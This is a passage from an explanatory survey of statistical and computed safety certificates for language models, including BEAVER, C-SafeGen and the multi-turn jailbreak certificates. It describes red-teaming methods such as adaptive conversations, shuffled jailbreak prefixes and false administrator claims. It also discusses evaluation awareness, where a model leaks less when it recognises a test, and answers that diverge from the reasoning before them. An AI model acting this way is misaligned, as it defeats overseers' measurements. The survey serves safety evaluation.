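They also certified email privacy, using Wadhwa and colleagues' method to bound the probability of a leak for each prompt. They report that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. The 24% is an average over ten specifications, each built on a different request. The guaranteed minimum was about 79% for three requests and zero for the other seven. These minimums were the same without the adversarial instructions, so those instructions didn't contribute to the 24%.

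Some of those instructions told the model that the user was authorised, or was a verified administrator. The oracle only checked for matches against a list, so it would correctly count a leak when an attacker lied about this, but would also wrongly count one when the user really was an administrator.

### If nobody can define harmlessness

Wadhwa and colleagues accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. A proof about a language model will therefore always concern some substitute for what people care about. They still defend verification, arguing that benchmarks and red teams use the same oracles to judge harm, so if the oracles are unreliable, all benchmarking is unreliable too.

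This seems right about automated benchmarks. A benchmark that uses a judge to count harmful answers is affected by the judge's mistakes, just as a certificate is, and it usually covers fewer cases.

The argument is weaker for human red teams, because a person can notice that something has gone wrong before anybody has written a rule against it. A red team also needs only one real failure, which people can examine closely, whereas a certificate of safety relies on the oracle's verdicts about a great many replies that nobody will read. A false alarm during a search wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but if the oracle misses a kind of violation during verification, the certificate is wrong about what it was supposed to rule out, and nothing in the procedure reveals the mistake.

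The objection is right that passing these oracles doesn't show that the assistant is harmless, but it goes too far. A guarantee about listed addresses is valuable to the people on the list, even if it doesn't cover other aspects of privacy. We also don't need to define harmlessness to show that an assistant lacks it. If a calculation establishes that the assistant will probably give Dana's address to a stranger, then the assistant isn't harmless on any sensible definition.

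Honesty is harder to restate as a property that can be checked. A substitute such as "makes no false statement on this list" would flag some lies, but also honest mistakes, and a model could pass while misleading people with true statements. Verifying the property with the same oracle a benchmark uses doesn't help if that oracle can't determine what the model was trying to do.

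## Estimating failure rates from samples

A company that trusts its oracle can estimate how often its email assistant leaks an address. It draws prompts at random, collects one reply to each, and counts the leaks. If 3,000 prompts produce no leaks, the true rate may not be zero, but it is unlikely to be large.

To see how large it could be, let $r$ be the true rate and $n$ the number of independent samples. Each sample is clean with probability $1-r$, so all of them are clean with probability $(1-r)^n$. The upper limit $u$ is the rate at which a perfectly clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

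$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a test of n independent samples finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 samples without a failure, the limit is 0.1%. The 95% describes the procedure. If the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one such test in twenty would find no failures. The 95% doesn't mean that the particular assistant tested has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

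An assistant that handles a million requests a day could leak about 1,000 times a day without contradicting this test's result. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would need about three million clean samples. A large developer could generate that many. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a million random samples for each of 50 harmful prompts, and its full set of certificates took roughly two weeks on eight NVIDIA H800 chips. Checking the replies is harder, because people can't read three million of them and an automated judge's false alarms would far outnumber failures this rare.

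### Counting failures when there are some

If the test does find leaks, the usual tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, define its two ends as the solutions of two equations. For $x$ failures in $n$ samples and a permitted error of $\alpha$ (0.05 for 95% confidence), they are

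$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\,p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

The lower end $p_L$ is the failure rate at which a sample would contain $x$ or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which it would contain $x$ or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Three leaks in 3,000 samples give an interval of 0.02% to 0.29%. With no leaks, the lower end is zero and the upper end is about $3.7/n$. This is slightly higher than the $3/n$ above because the two-sided method allows a 2.5% error at each end instead of 5% at the upper end alone.

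The method doesn't use a bell-curve approximation, so it works for small samples, though the intervals are wide. The specifications Chaudhary and colleagues wrote in Lumos use 50, 200 or 1,000 samples. If half the samples failed, the 95% intervals would be 36–64%, 43–57% and 47–53%, respectively.

A confidence level that holds for each certificate may not hold for a whole set of them. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* claims 99% confidence for each prompt separately, and states that it does not claim 99% for all 50 together. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 claims is wrong could be as high as 40%.

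### Certificates over a prompt distribution

A statistical bound becomes a certificate once someone states the population it applies to. That population can include far more prompts than anyone could run. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* that a benchmark of 20 conversations with five questions each tests 20 conversations, but the same 100 questions can form up to 10 billion sequences of five. A random sample of 50 sequences bounds the failure rate over all 10 billion as well as it would over 10,000, because the width of the interval depends on the sample, not on the size of the population.

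Wang and colleagues certify the probability that a conversation goes wrong. They see little use in certifying that none does, because the space of conversations is so large that a bad one can be found for any model. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) certify a probability of bias for the same reason in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*.

Their property compares replies to prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. For example, a model receives the same unfinished sentence about a profession twice, once about a man and once about a woman, and a bias detector compares the two completions. The researchers put a random prefix in front of both prompts, drawn from one of three distributions:

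- random tokens from the model's vocabulary;
- a well-known jailbreak with instructions from other jailbreaks shuffled into it and a few tokens changed at random;
- the same jailbreak with random noise added to its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model (possible only for models that anyone can download).

Each certificate used 50 samples and 95% confidence, and took a minute or two. On 250 sentences about professions, GPT-4 was unbiased 99.8% of the time without a prefix. With a prefix of random tokens, its certified probability of an unbiased result was 92–100%, averaged over the 250 certificates. With the shuffled jailbreaks, it fell to 80–96%. GPT-4 was still unbiased 99.9% of the time with the unshuffled jailbreak, so a benchmark that used only that text would not have revealed the problem. Mistral-7B, a small open model, went from 100% without a prefix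 to 22–42% with the shuffled jailbreaks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's interval with random tokens was 93–100%, the best possible result with 50 samples. A model biased once in a million replies would nearly always get the same certificate as one biased once in a thousand. The detector agreed with people in only 76% of cases, and some models scored well because they refused to answer.

The same approach can certify that a model gets facts right. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh proposed it for knowledge comprehension in *QuaCer-C* (2024) and applied it to medicine and general question answering in *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026). Their prompts come from a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which drug treats which disease, with synonyms and distracting text mixed in. In a Lumos version, the program picks a drug at random, then a disease it treats and another disease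 that rules it out, and asks the model which drug fits both conditions. It adds three wrong options, excluding any drug that would also be correct. The answer key comes from the graph, so this kind of certificate doesn't need a judge to decide what is true.

### How the choice of conversations changes the result

Wang and colleagues certified conversations in which a user tries to get dangerous information over several turns. They took 68 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each one, language models wrote related but less harmful questions, of which the researchers kept 100 and linked the ones with similar meanings. They then drew conversations in four ways:

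- Random: unrelated picks from the 100 questions, each with a 20% chance of a jailbreak in front.
- Path: each question is linked to the one before.
- Targeted path: the same, but the last question must be close to the harmful request.
- Adaptive: if the model answers, the next question probably moves closer to the harmful request. If the model refuses, it probably moves away.

A conversation counted as a failure if GPT-4o, acting as judge, found that any reply revealed what the harmful request asked for. The researchers drew 50 conversations for each request and each method. These are the median 95% intervals for the probability of failure in the cybercrime cases:

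| Model | Random | Path | Targeted path | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–7% |

All four models date from 2025 or earlier, but one pattern across the rows is relevant to newer certificates: no single distribution is the most dangerous for every model. The random conversations with jailbreaks were the most dangerous for DeepSeek-R1 and the least dangerous for Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b. A developer who certified Claude Sonnet 4 on random conversations alone could report a median upper limit of 21%, although the adaptive conversations had a median *lower* limit of about 20%.

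The table also compares different kinds of system. Wang and colleagues attribute much of Nova Premier's low risk to built-in guardrails, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues switched off Gemini's safety filters for their bias certificates to assess the model's training.

Conversations also revealed failures that single questions did not. In 157 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime request and method, the certified lower limit on DeepSeek-R1's failure rate in conversations was more than five percentage points above its failure rate on isolated questions. A model may refuse a question asked alone but answer it in the middle of a harmless discussion, and earlier turns can make its answer more specific.

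### C-SafeGen

The certificates described so far measure a model as it is. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) adds a guardrail that changes what the model writes, then bounds the risk of the resulting text.

The guardrail checks the response one claim (roughly a sentence) at a time. If it scores the text so far as too risky, the software deletes the latest claim and has the model write another. If the model keeps getting stuck, the software disturbs the model's stored internal state to make it try something different.

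To get the bound, the researchers run the whole system on $N$ calibration prompts. For each reply, the guardrail gives a risk score between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe), and $\hat R$ is the average score. Clopper-Pearson counts failures and can't handle scores in between, so Kang and colleagues use two inequalities that hold for any scores from 0 to 1 and take whichever gives the lower limit. The first, a version of Hoeffding's inequality, gives the value $b$ above $\hat R$ that solves

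$$\hat R\ln\frac{\hat R}{b} + (1-\hat R)\ln\frac{1-\hat R}{1-b} = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted error. If every score is zero, this reduces to $b = 1-\delta^{1/N}$, the formula for a test with no failures. For an average score of 0.02 over 1,000 prompts, the better of the two limits is just over 0.03 at 95% confidence.

The theorem's proof bounds only the average score, although the theorem as written seems to bound the score of each reply. An average of 0.03 could mean that three replies in a hundred are as unsafe as the scale allows.

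The bound holds only if the calibration prompts are a random sample of the prompts the system will receive and the developer fixes the settings in advance. Trying many settings and reporting the best would make the bound too optimistic. A second theorem corrects for this by dividing the permitted error among all the settings tried.

Kang and colleagues tested the system on two public sets of harmful requests, with automatically generated jailbreak text attached. Their method had the lowest risk scores of the six they compared. Every setting they certified for an average risk of 0.10 stayed below that level in testing. The system took about seven seconds per reply, or under five when it reused earlier computation. Generating ten replies and keeping the safest took over 40 seconds.

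These results depend heavily on the guardrail, as the researchers acknowledge. Their main comparison used ShieldGemma, and a judge of that name missed half of the harmful answers in the test by Eiras and colleagues. The guardrail also both filters the replies and scores them. Once the software has deleted everything the guardrail flags, most of the remaining harm will be harm the guardrail can't detect, so the average score can be close to zero however much harm remains. Scoring the final replies with human labels, or at least with an unrelated judge, would give a much more informative bound.

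According to a third theorem, deleting and rewriting claims removes the unsafe replies without changing the relative probabilities of the rest. The theorem assumes that a flagged passage stays unsafe whatever follows, which fails if the next sentence explains that the passage is a myth. It seems to be wrong even with this assumption. Suppose a model opens with sentence A or sentence B equally often, and half of the continuations of A are unsafe but none of B's are. If the unsafe replies were removed, a third of the remaining replies would open with A. But the software rewrites only the latest claim, so its replies still open with A half the time. This doesn't affect the risk bound, which comes from the replies the system actually produced.

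### Failures too rare to sample

Random sampling provides almost no information about failures much rarer than one in $n$. Nazeri and colleagues asked Phi-4, a Microsoft model, for the ingredients of an explosive, and sampled replies up to a budget of 1,000 tokens. They saw no harmful reply, so the Clopper-Pearson interval ran from zero to 26%. (A calculation from the model's token probabilities proved that the true rate was above zero, if only by a minute amount.)

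One way to learn more from the same number of samples is importance sampling. The tester samples from an altered model that fails much more often, then corrects for the alteration. If $p(y)$ is the probability of reply $y$ under the real model and $g(y)$ its probability under the altered one, each failure counts as $p(y)/g(y)$ instead of 1. Say the altered email assistant leaks in half its replies, and each leaking reply is 500,000 times as likely as under the real assistant. Then 200 samples contain about 100 leaks, each counting as 1/500,000, and the estimated rate is

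$$\frac{100 \times 1/500{,}000}{200} = \text{one in a million}.$$

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell and colleagues, 2026) uses unsafe versions of a model in this way, according to Nazeri and colleagues.

The estimate is right on average if the altered model can produce every reply that counts as a failure, but it can be badly wrong in a particular sample. If half of the real assistant's leaks spell the address out in words, and the altered model hardly ever does that, then 200 samples will probably contain no such leak. The tester will then report half the true rate and be unable to detect the mistake from the sample. A guaranteed upper limit would require a known cap on $p(y)/g(y)$ for all failures, including kinds nobody has seen.

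Testers can also extrapolate, as Jones, Tong and colleagues do in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A prompt can come close to causing a failure without causing one, so a tester estimates the probability of a bad reply to each sampled prompt and looks at how the highest probabilities grow with the sample size. Suppose the worst of 1,000 prompts has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a leak, and the worst of 10,000 has a one in 1,000 chance. If the trend continues, the worst of a million prompts will cause a leak one time in ten. But the trend may not continue, because testers can learn little from ordinary emails about a jailbreak that nobody has tried. One such prompt among the million could cause a leak every time.

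Nazeri and colleagues classify this work, along with Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, as empirical estimates without theoretical guarantees. That seems fair, but the estimates are still useful. A developer choosing between two models would rather have a rough estimate for each than two intervals that both start at zero. However, the developer shouldn't report the estimate as an upper limit.

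### When real use differs from the test

The ordinary bounds avoid these problems, but they assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. Even a small difference between the two matters when the certified rate is low. Suppose the company has certified a leak rate of at most 0.1%, and then 1% of its customers start sending emails in a format the test did not include. If the assistant leaks on all of those, the overall rate can reach about 1.1%, or 11,000 leaks in a million requests instead of the certified maximum of 1,000.

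The test software must also sample replies the same way the deployed system does. Testers often use greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most likely token, because it makes results repeatable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) found that greedy decoding systematically underestimates risk when the deployed system samples at random. For the stronger, more safety-tuned models, most of the risk came from prompts whose greedy reply was harmless. Temperature can make a similar difference. Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful replies to one prompt when they sampled at a temperature of 0.7, but found four at 1.0.

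### Attackers don't draw at random

Even an attacker who knows nothing about the system can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-q)^k$. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 63% for 1,000 attempts and 95% for 3,000. The same formula gives the chance that a test finds at least one failure. The company's 3,000 clean samples therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates of about 0.1% or higher, at which an attacker making 3,000 attempts would have at least a 95% chance of getting an address.

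Most attackers will do better than that, because they choose their prompts. An average rate of 0.1% might mean that every prompt leaks one time in a thousand, or that one prompt in a thousand leaks every time. The certificate is the same in both cases, but in the second an attacker who finds a leaking prompt can reuse it and share it with others.

Researchers can include an attacker in the distribution they sample from, as Wang and colleagues did with their adaptive conversations. The certificate then covers only an attacker who follows that rule with those 100 questions, and an attacker with a better rule may succeed far more often. In their work on bias, Chaudhary and colleagues say that their certificates cover average behaviour, not the worst case.

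### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods also assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in use. The simplest way this assumption can fail is if the model saw the test during training. Chaudhary and colleagues mention this as a weakness of popular benchmarks. Drawing fresh prompts from a huge distribution largely solves it.

Fresh prompts don't help if the model can recognise the style of a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. Some models have written during a test that they were probably being tested. Such a remark doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour, and a model that makes no remark may still have recognised the test. The prompts used for the certificates in this section would be easy to tell apart from ordinary email, since many begin with random tokens or a famous jailbreak.

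Suppose an assistant leaks in 1% of real requests, but recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and never leaks in those. Its leak rate in testing will be 0.1%. A test with 30,000 samples would find about 30 leaks and give a 95% interval of roughly 0.07% to 0.14%, which excludes the true rate. More samples would narrow the interval but not move it closer to 1%.

The company can largely avoid this problem, and the mismatch between test and real prompts, by sampling from real use. If its privacy rules allow, it could pick 3,000 of last month's replies at random and have people read them. The model then has no test to recognise, and the prompts are the ones customers sent. But customers have already received those replies, so the audit finds leaks only after they have happened. The audit also can't account for an attacker who turns up next month.

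## Computed bounds on what a model may answer to one prompt

A developer who can read a model's token probabilities can check for leaks without waiting for one to appear in a sample. There are far too many possible replies to list them all, but a program can list the most probable ones, calculate the probability of each, and track the total probability of the rest.

BEAVER, a program by Wadhwa and colleagues, takes one prompt at a time and calculates an interval that contains the probability that the model's reply satisfies the specification. The interval has no confidence level because the calculation involves no sampling.

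### How BEAVER works

BEAVER builds a tree in which each branch is the beginning of a reply. A branch's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The tree starts with the empty reply, which has probability 1. Expanding a branch takes one forward pass (a single run of the model) and replaces the branch with all its one-token continuations. A branch is finished when it reaches the end token or the maximum length, and the oracle can then check it.

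The tips of the branches make up the frontier. Each tip belongs to one of three sets: finished replies that satisfy the specification ($C$), finished replies that violate it ($V$), and branches that are still unresolved ($U$). BEAVER repeats three steps:

1. Take the most probable branch in $U$.
2. If it is unfinished, expand it. If it is finished, run the oracle and move the reply to $C$ or $V$.
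3. Work out the new lower and upper limits.

It stops when no branch in $U$ has a probability above a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, or when it has used up its budget of forward passes. With $\mu(s)$ for the probability of a branch $s$, the limits are

$$P_{LB} = \sum_{s \in C} \mu(s), \qquad P_{UB} = \sum_{s \in C} \mu(s) + \sum_{s \in U} \mu(s).$$

The lower limit is exact if every unresolved branch ends in a violation, and the upper limit is exact if none does.

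Suppose a stranger asks the email assistant for Dana's address. After a few steps, BEAVER has found finished replies without a leak, with a total probability of 0.70. One unfinished branch, A, begins "Her address is" and has probability 0.20. Many smaller branches share the other 0.10. BEAVER then works through A and finds leaks with a total probability of 0.16. Unfinished replies in A hold the remaining 0.04.

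| | Finished, no leak | Leaks | Unresolved | Probability of no leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before expanding A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | between 0.70 and 1.00 |
| After expanding A | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.14 | between 0.70 and 0.84 |

The researchers classify each prompt by comparing its interval with a threshold of 0.9. A prompt is risky if the whole interval lies below the threshold, safe if the whole interval lies above it, and open if the interval contains it. This prompt was open before BEAVER expanded A and is now certified risky.

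### Why the limits are sound, and in what sense BEAVER is optimal

Every possible reply has either been checked by the oracle or continues exactly one unresolved branch, so the tree counts each reply exactly once. If replies always end, which a maximum length ensures, the probabilities of all the finished replies that continue a branch add up to the branch's probability. Expanding a branch therefore changes neither bound, and running the oracle either raises the lower bound or reduces the upper one. The interval can only narrow, and it is valid whenever somebody stops the program.

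With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, the tree would soon become unmanageable. BEAVER therefore keeps at most 500 continuations at each expansion and drops the least likely ones, which hold about 1% of the probability. It treats the dropped continuations as permanently unresolved, so the upper and lower bounds remain sound but can't quite meet.

When no later text can undo a violation, BEAVER can run the oracle on an unfinished branch and discard the whole branch if it fails. Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that writes shell commands and must not delete files. Without early checks, BEAVER needs eight forward passes to reach a tolerance of 0.08, and the upper limit is 0.91, which leaves the prompt unresolved. With early checks, it needs five passes, and the upper limit falls to 0.83.

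The researchers also prove that expanding the most probable branch first reaches any given tolerance in the fewest forward passes. A branch is never more probable than the shorter branch it grew from. So to leave no unresolved branch above 0.01, a program has to expand every unfinished branch above 0.01, and BEAVER expands only those. The theorem covers programs that start from an empty tree, expand one branch per forward pass and consult the oracle only on finished replies, so a program that checks replies before they are finished can need fewer passes.

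The theorem is about tolerance, which limits the probability of each unresolved branch but not their total, so it isn't quite what a developer cares about. In the toy example without early checks, no unresolved branch was above 0.08, but their total was 0.33. A program that better predicted where the violations are could certify a risky prompt sooner, but in practice the gain seems small. The researchers tried a rule that favours branches close to known violations. On insecure code, it certified 105 prompts as risky for one model instead of 103, but used 30% more forward passes.

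### Results for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each of three tasks, they drew 300 prompts from thousands that each combined a request with adversarial instructions.

- Privacy: the model has to supply an email address, and the oracle looks for any address on the Enron list. Replies have at most 16 tokens.
- Insecure code: the model continues a C or C++ file that breaks off just before a line with a known weakness. The oracle consists of 64 rules that describe insecure patterns. Replies have at most 32 tokens.
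- Toxicity: the model completes a provocative sentence, and the oracle is a trained classifier called Detoxify. A reply fails if it, or any beginning of it, has a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. Replies again have at most 32 tokens.

The table gives the number of prompts that BEAVER found risky, safe and open, in that order.

| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
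| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Of its 4,500 verdicts, BEAVER certified risk in 2,329 and safety in 1,073. The researchers designed the prompts to provoke violations, which explains part of the imbalance. The threshold probably explains much of the rest. BEAVER can certify a prompt as risky once it finds violations with a total probability above 0.10, but to certify one as safe it must find acceptable replies with a total probability of 0.90. More computation therefore mostly adds safe verdicts. When the researchers lowered the tolerance for Qwen3-4B on insecure code from 0.01 to 0.0001, prompts certified as safe rose from 24 to 93, while those certified as risky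 rose only from 100 to 108. The number of forward passes per prompt rose from about 220 to about 6,100.

The standard for a "safe" verdict is also lenient. An assistant that gives a stranger Dana's address in eight replies out of a thousand would pass, because 0.992 is above 0.9. A company could raise the threshold to 0.999, but BEAVER would then have to account for 99.9% of the probability. At the settings in these experiments, it dropped an average of 0.15% of the probability on privacy, 1.8% on toxicity and 2.4% on insecure code before it had checked anything. It therefore couldn't certify a typical prompt at that threshold without pruning less and running longer.

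Verifying a prompt took about two minutes on the two longer tasks and 3.5 seconds on the privacy task. The software handled 32 prompts at once, so a whole task took under 25 minutes on one GPU, or on two GPUs for the largest model. Model size was not the main difficulty. On the toxicity task, Llama-3.3-70B needed fewer forward passes per prompt than Gemma-3-12B, although each pass takes more computation in a larger model.

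### The comparison with sampling

The researchers compared BEAVER with a "sampling verifier", which draws complete replies at random and runs the oracle on each new one. It adds the probability of an acceptable reply to the lower limit and subtracts the probability of a violation from the upper limit. BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on toxicity, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On insecure code it certified only 1.2 times as many. On privacy the verdicts were nearly the same, but the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many forward passes because it kept drawing the same few addresses, and repeats don't change the limits.

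The gap on toxicity is presumably large because toxic answers can be worded in many ways. BEAVER can discard a whole branch at the first toxic phrase, whereas the sampling verifier removes one exact wording at a time.

However, most people who sample replies would instead count violations and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval. Gemma-3-12B's replies were toxic with an average probability of at least 68%. If a tester sees seven toxic replies in ten, the 95% interval starts at 35%, well above the 10% needed to call the prompt risky. Ten replies of 32 tokens take at most 320 forward passes, compared with the 595 that BEAVER used per prompt on this model. When violations are frequent, ordinary sampling therefore takes less computation than either verifier, and it is enough if the developer can accept some chance of error.

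BEAVER's proof leaves no such chance, but its results vary slightly between runs. When the researchers repeated a run with identical settings, 3 to 6 of the 300 verdicts changed, because the software serving the model returned slightly different probabilities, which the proof assumes are exact.

### From single prompts to a population

The 300 prompts for each task are a random sample, so the verdicts also bound the share of risky prompts in the whole population, as with the 42% for privacy. On insecure code, with 95% confidence, at least 27% of the adversarial contexts are risky for each model, and at least 46% for Llama-3.3-70B. On toxicity, the lower bound is between 83% and 90% for Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, but 14% for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

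This calculation counts open prompts as not risky, so the minimums hold however many prompts BEAVER leaves open. The upper ends of the same intervals are much less useful, because they limit only the share of prompts that BEAVER would label risky, and any number of the open prompts could be risky too.

### Do answers follow the written reasoning?

Many recent models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a developer may read it to judge whether the answer will be safe. This works only if the answer follows from the reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether it does by sampling a chain, holding it fixed, and running BEAVER on the answers that could come after it. They used two reasoning models and drew 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task.

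On toxicity, the answers were mostly consistent with the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 103 chains contained a decision to refuse, and the answer was certified risky after six of them. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, it was certified risky after nine of 301. On insecure code, among chains whose draft code passed the oracle, the answer was certified risky after 11 of 49 for the DeepSeek model and 80 of 164 for the Qwen3 model.

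In the cases the researchers inspected from that 49%, the draft passed because it stopped before the dangerous line, which the answer then included. The test shows that a developer can miss a risk by checking the reasoning, but it is only weak evidence that the models reason their way to secure code and then write something else. Ten prompts per task is also a small sample.

The test also showed that refusals are hard to certify. Of the 301 chains in which Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking decided to refuse, only one led to an answer that BEAVER could certify as safe. A model can phrase a refusal in many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance, so most of the probability stays unresolved even if all of those replies are harmless.

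For a reasoning model, each interval applies to only one chain of reasoning. On nine of the ten code prompts, DeepSeek's model was risky after some chains and safe after others. A bound over all the chains would require including the reasoning in the tree, and the reasoning is usually much longer than 32 tokens. The researchers sampled chains instead, so their conclusions about a model are statistical.

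### A search guided by the model's internal activity

BEAVER is inefficient at finding very rare violations because it expands ordinary replies first. Nazeri and colleagues instead search where harm seems likely. They take 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt, written by a model without restrictions, and record the tested model's internal activity as it processes each one. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives a direction in the model's internal space that tends to go with harmful text.

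The program scores every unfinished branch by its probability and by how closely the model's internal activity on that branch matches this direction. It expands the branch with the highest score and keeps only the 10 or 20 most probable continuations. If the oracle flags a branch, the program adds the branch's probability to a running total. The program uses half its budget for this search and the other half for extending the most promising branches with their most likely tokens.

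The running total is a valid lower limit on the probability of harm even if the direction is meaningless, because the probabilities of separate harmful branches can't add up to more than the true probability. A poor direction only makes the limit lower. The published pseudocode for the second half of the search doesn't remove a branch after counting it, so it could count the same branch twice, though presumably the program that produced the results does remove it. The method gives no upper limit on harm, so it can show that a prompt is unsafe but not that it is safe.

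The computed limits are tiny. The highest for Phi-4 on the question about an explosive was about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. For a similar question to Llama 3.2 3B, it was about $6 \times 10^{-7}$, or roughly one harmful reply every two days if people sent that exact prompt a million times a day. The true rates may be far higher. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 found harmful replies 5% to 10% of the time, depending on the settings, but the computed limits were around $5 \times 10^{-16}$. Anyone using this method should therefore take an ordinary sample first.

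The harmful replies that the search finds may be more useful than the bounds, since a developer can use them in further training. With Phi-4, the search found that "IAA", an unlikely but always available opening, led the model to give ingredients it otherwise withheld. The oracles were mostly short word lists, though, and a reply naming a general-purpose networking tool counted as harmful even if it came with a warning.

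Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this guided search and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, with roughly equal budgets. On the code task, the guided search certified 12 prompts as risky for one model and 13 for another, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. On the toxicity task, the guided search certified 6 and 20, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. But the threshold for "risky" was a violation rate of 10%, and the guided search is meant for much rarer failures, which this comparison doesn't test.

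If an estimate will do, importance sampling is another option for rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

### Leaks of memorised text

Lower limits can be much closer to the true value when the violation is a text that the model has memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and estimate how likely it is to continue with the original text, allowing a few changed tokens. Adding up the probabilities of all variants is infeasible, since a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two substitutions. Their program instead keeps only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each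 step, then adds up the probabilities of those that end up close enough to the original.

For one passage of *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 7B, this method gave a guaranteed minimum of about 1%, which was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples, using about as much computation as 20 samples. With another model, the exact continuation of a passage had a probability of 14%, but three near matches (including the exact one) had a combined probability of 36%. A privacy oracle that counts only exact matches would have missed more than half of that risk. The method works because memorisation concentrates the probability on a few continuations. It can't show that a model won't leak a passage, because it ignores every continuation outside the 20 it examines.

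### Longer replies

An email assistant's replies often run to hundreds of tokens, but this needn't make BEAVER much slower. Fewer than $1/\epsilon$ partial replies of any one length can each have a probability above $\epsilon$, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. BEAVER therefore needs fewer than $L/\epsilon$ forward passes for replies of up to $L$ tokens.

Longer replies make the interval wider. If a model always gives its preferred token a probability of 0.9, its most probable 32-token reply has a probability of 0.034, far above a tolerance of 0.001, but its most probable 500-token reply has a probability of about $10^{-23}$. BEAVER would never finish a reply that long, so it couldn't certify the prompt as safe. It could still certify risk if the violations came early in the replies.

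*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar tree and has the same problem. At each step, the tree keeps just enough tokens to cover a share $\alpha$ of the probability, a rule taken from *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025). After $L$ tokens, the tree is guaranteed to cover only $\alpha^L$ of the probability, or less if a separate cap on the number of tokens cuts it further. With $\alpha = 0.99$ and no further cuts, that is 72% after 32 tokens and less than 1% after 500.

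Cutting replies short keeps the tree manageable, but it weakens the safe verdicts. BEAVER counts a reply as finished when it reaches the maximum length, so an apology that fills the first 16 tokens passes the privacy oracle even if the address would come next. The risky verdicts don't have this problem, because a longer reply would still contain the address.

Less random sampling leaves far fewer prompts open. The main results apply to the model's raw probabilities, at a temperature of 1. Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the code task for Qwen3-4B at a temperature of 0.7, with unlikely tokens cut off. Open prompts dropped from 144 to 9 and safe ones rose from 53 to 189, with about a quarter of the forward passes. The number of risky prompts hardly changed. A company that has fixed its sampling settings should therefore verify the model under those settings.

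### One prompt at a time

A bound for one prompt can still reveal a risk that a single reply does not. Kapoor and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to four small models, which refused them all under greedy decoding. Yet the computed probability of a harmful continuation was 21% for Mistral-7B and 0.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

But Qwen2.5-7B's figure didn't stay low when the researchers put each request into 18 known jailbreak templates. Taking the highest probability that any template produced gave 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and 78% for Mistral-7B. A developer with access to the token probabilities can calculate a bound for each known template, but an attacker can write a new one.

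## Proofs that cover a whole set of prompts

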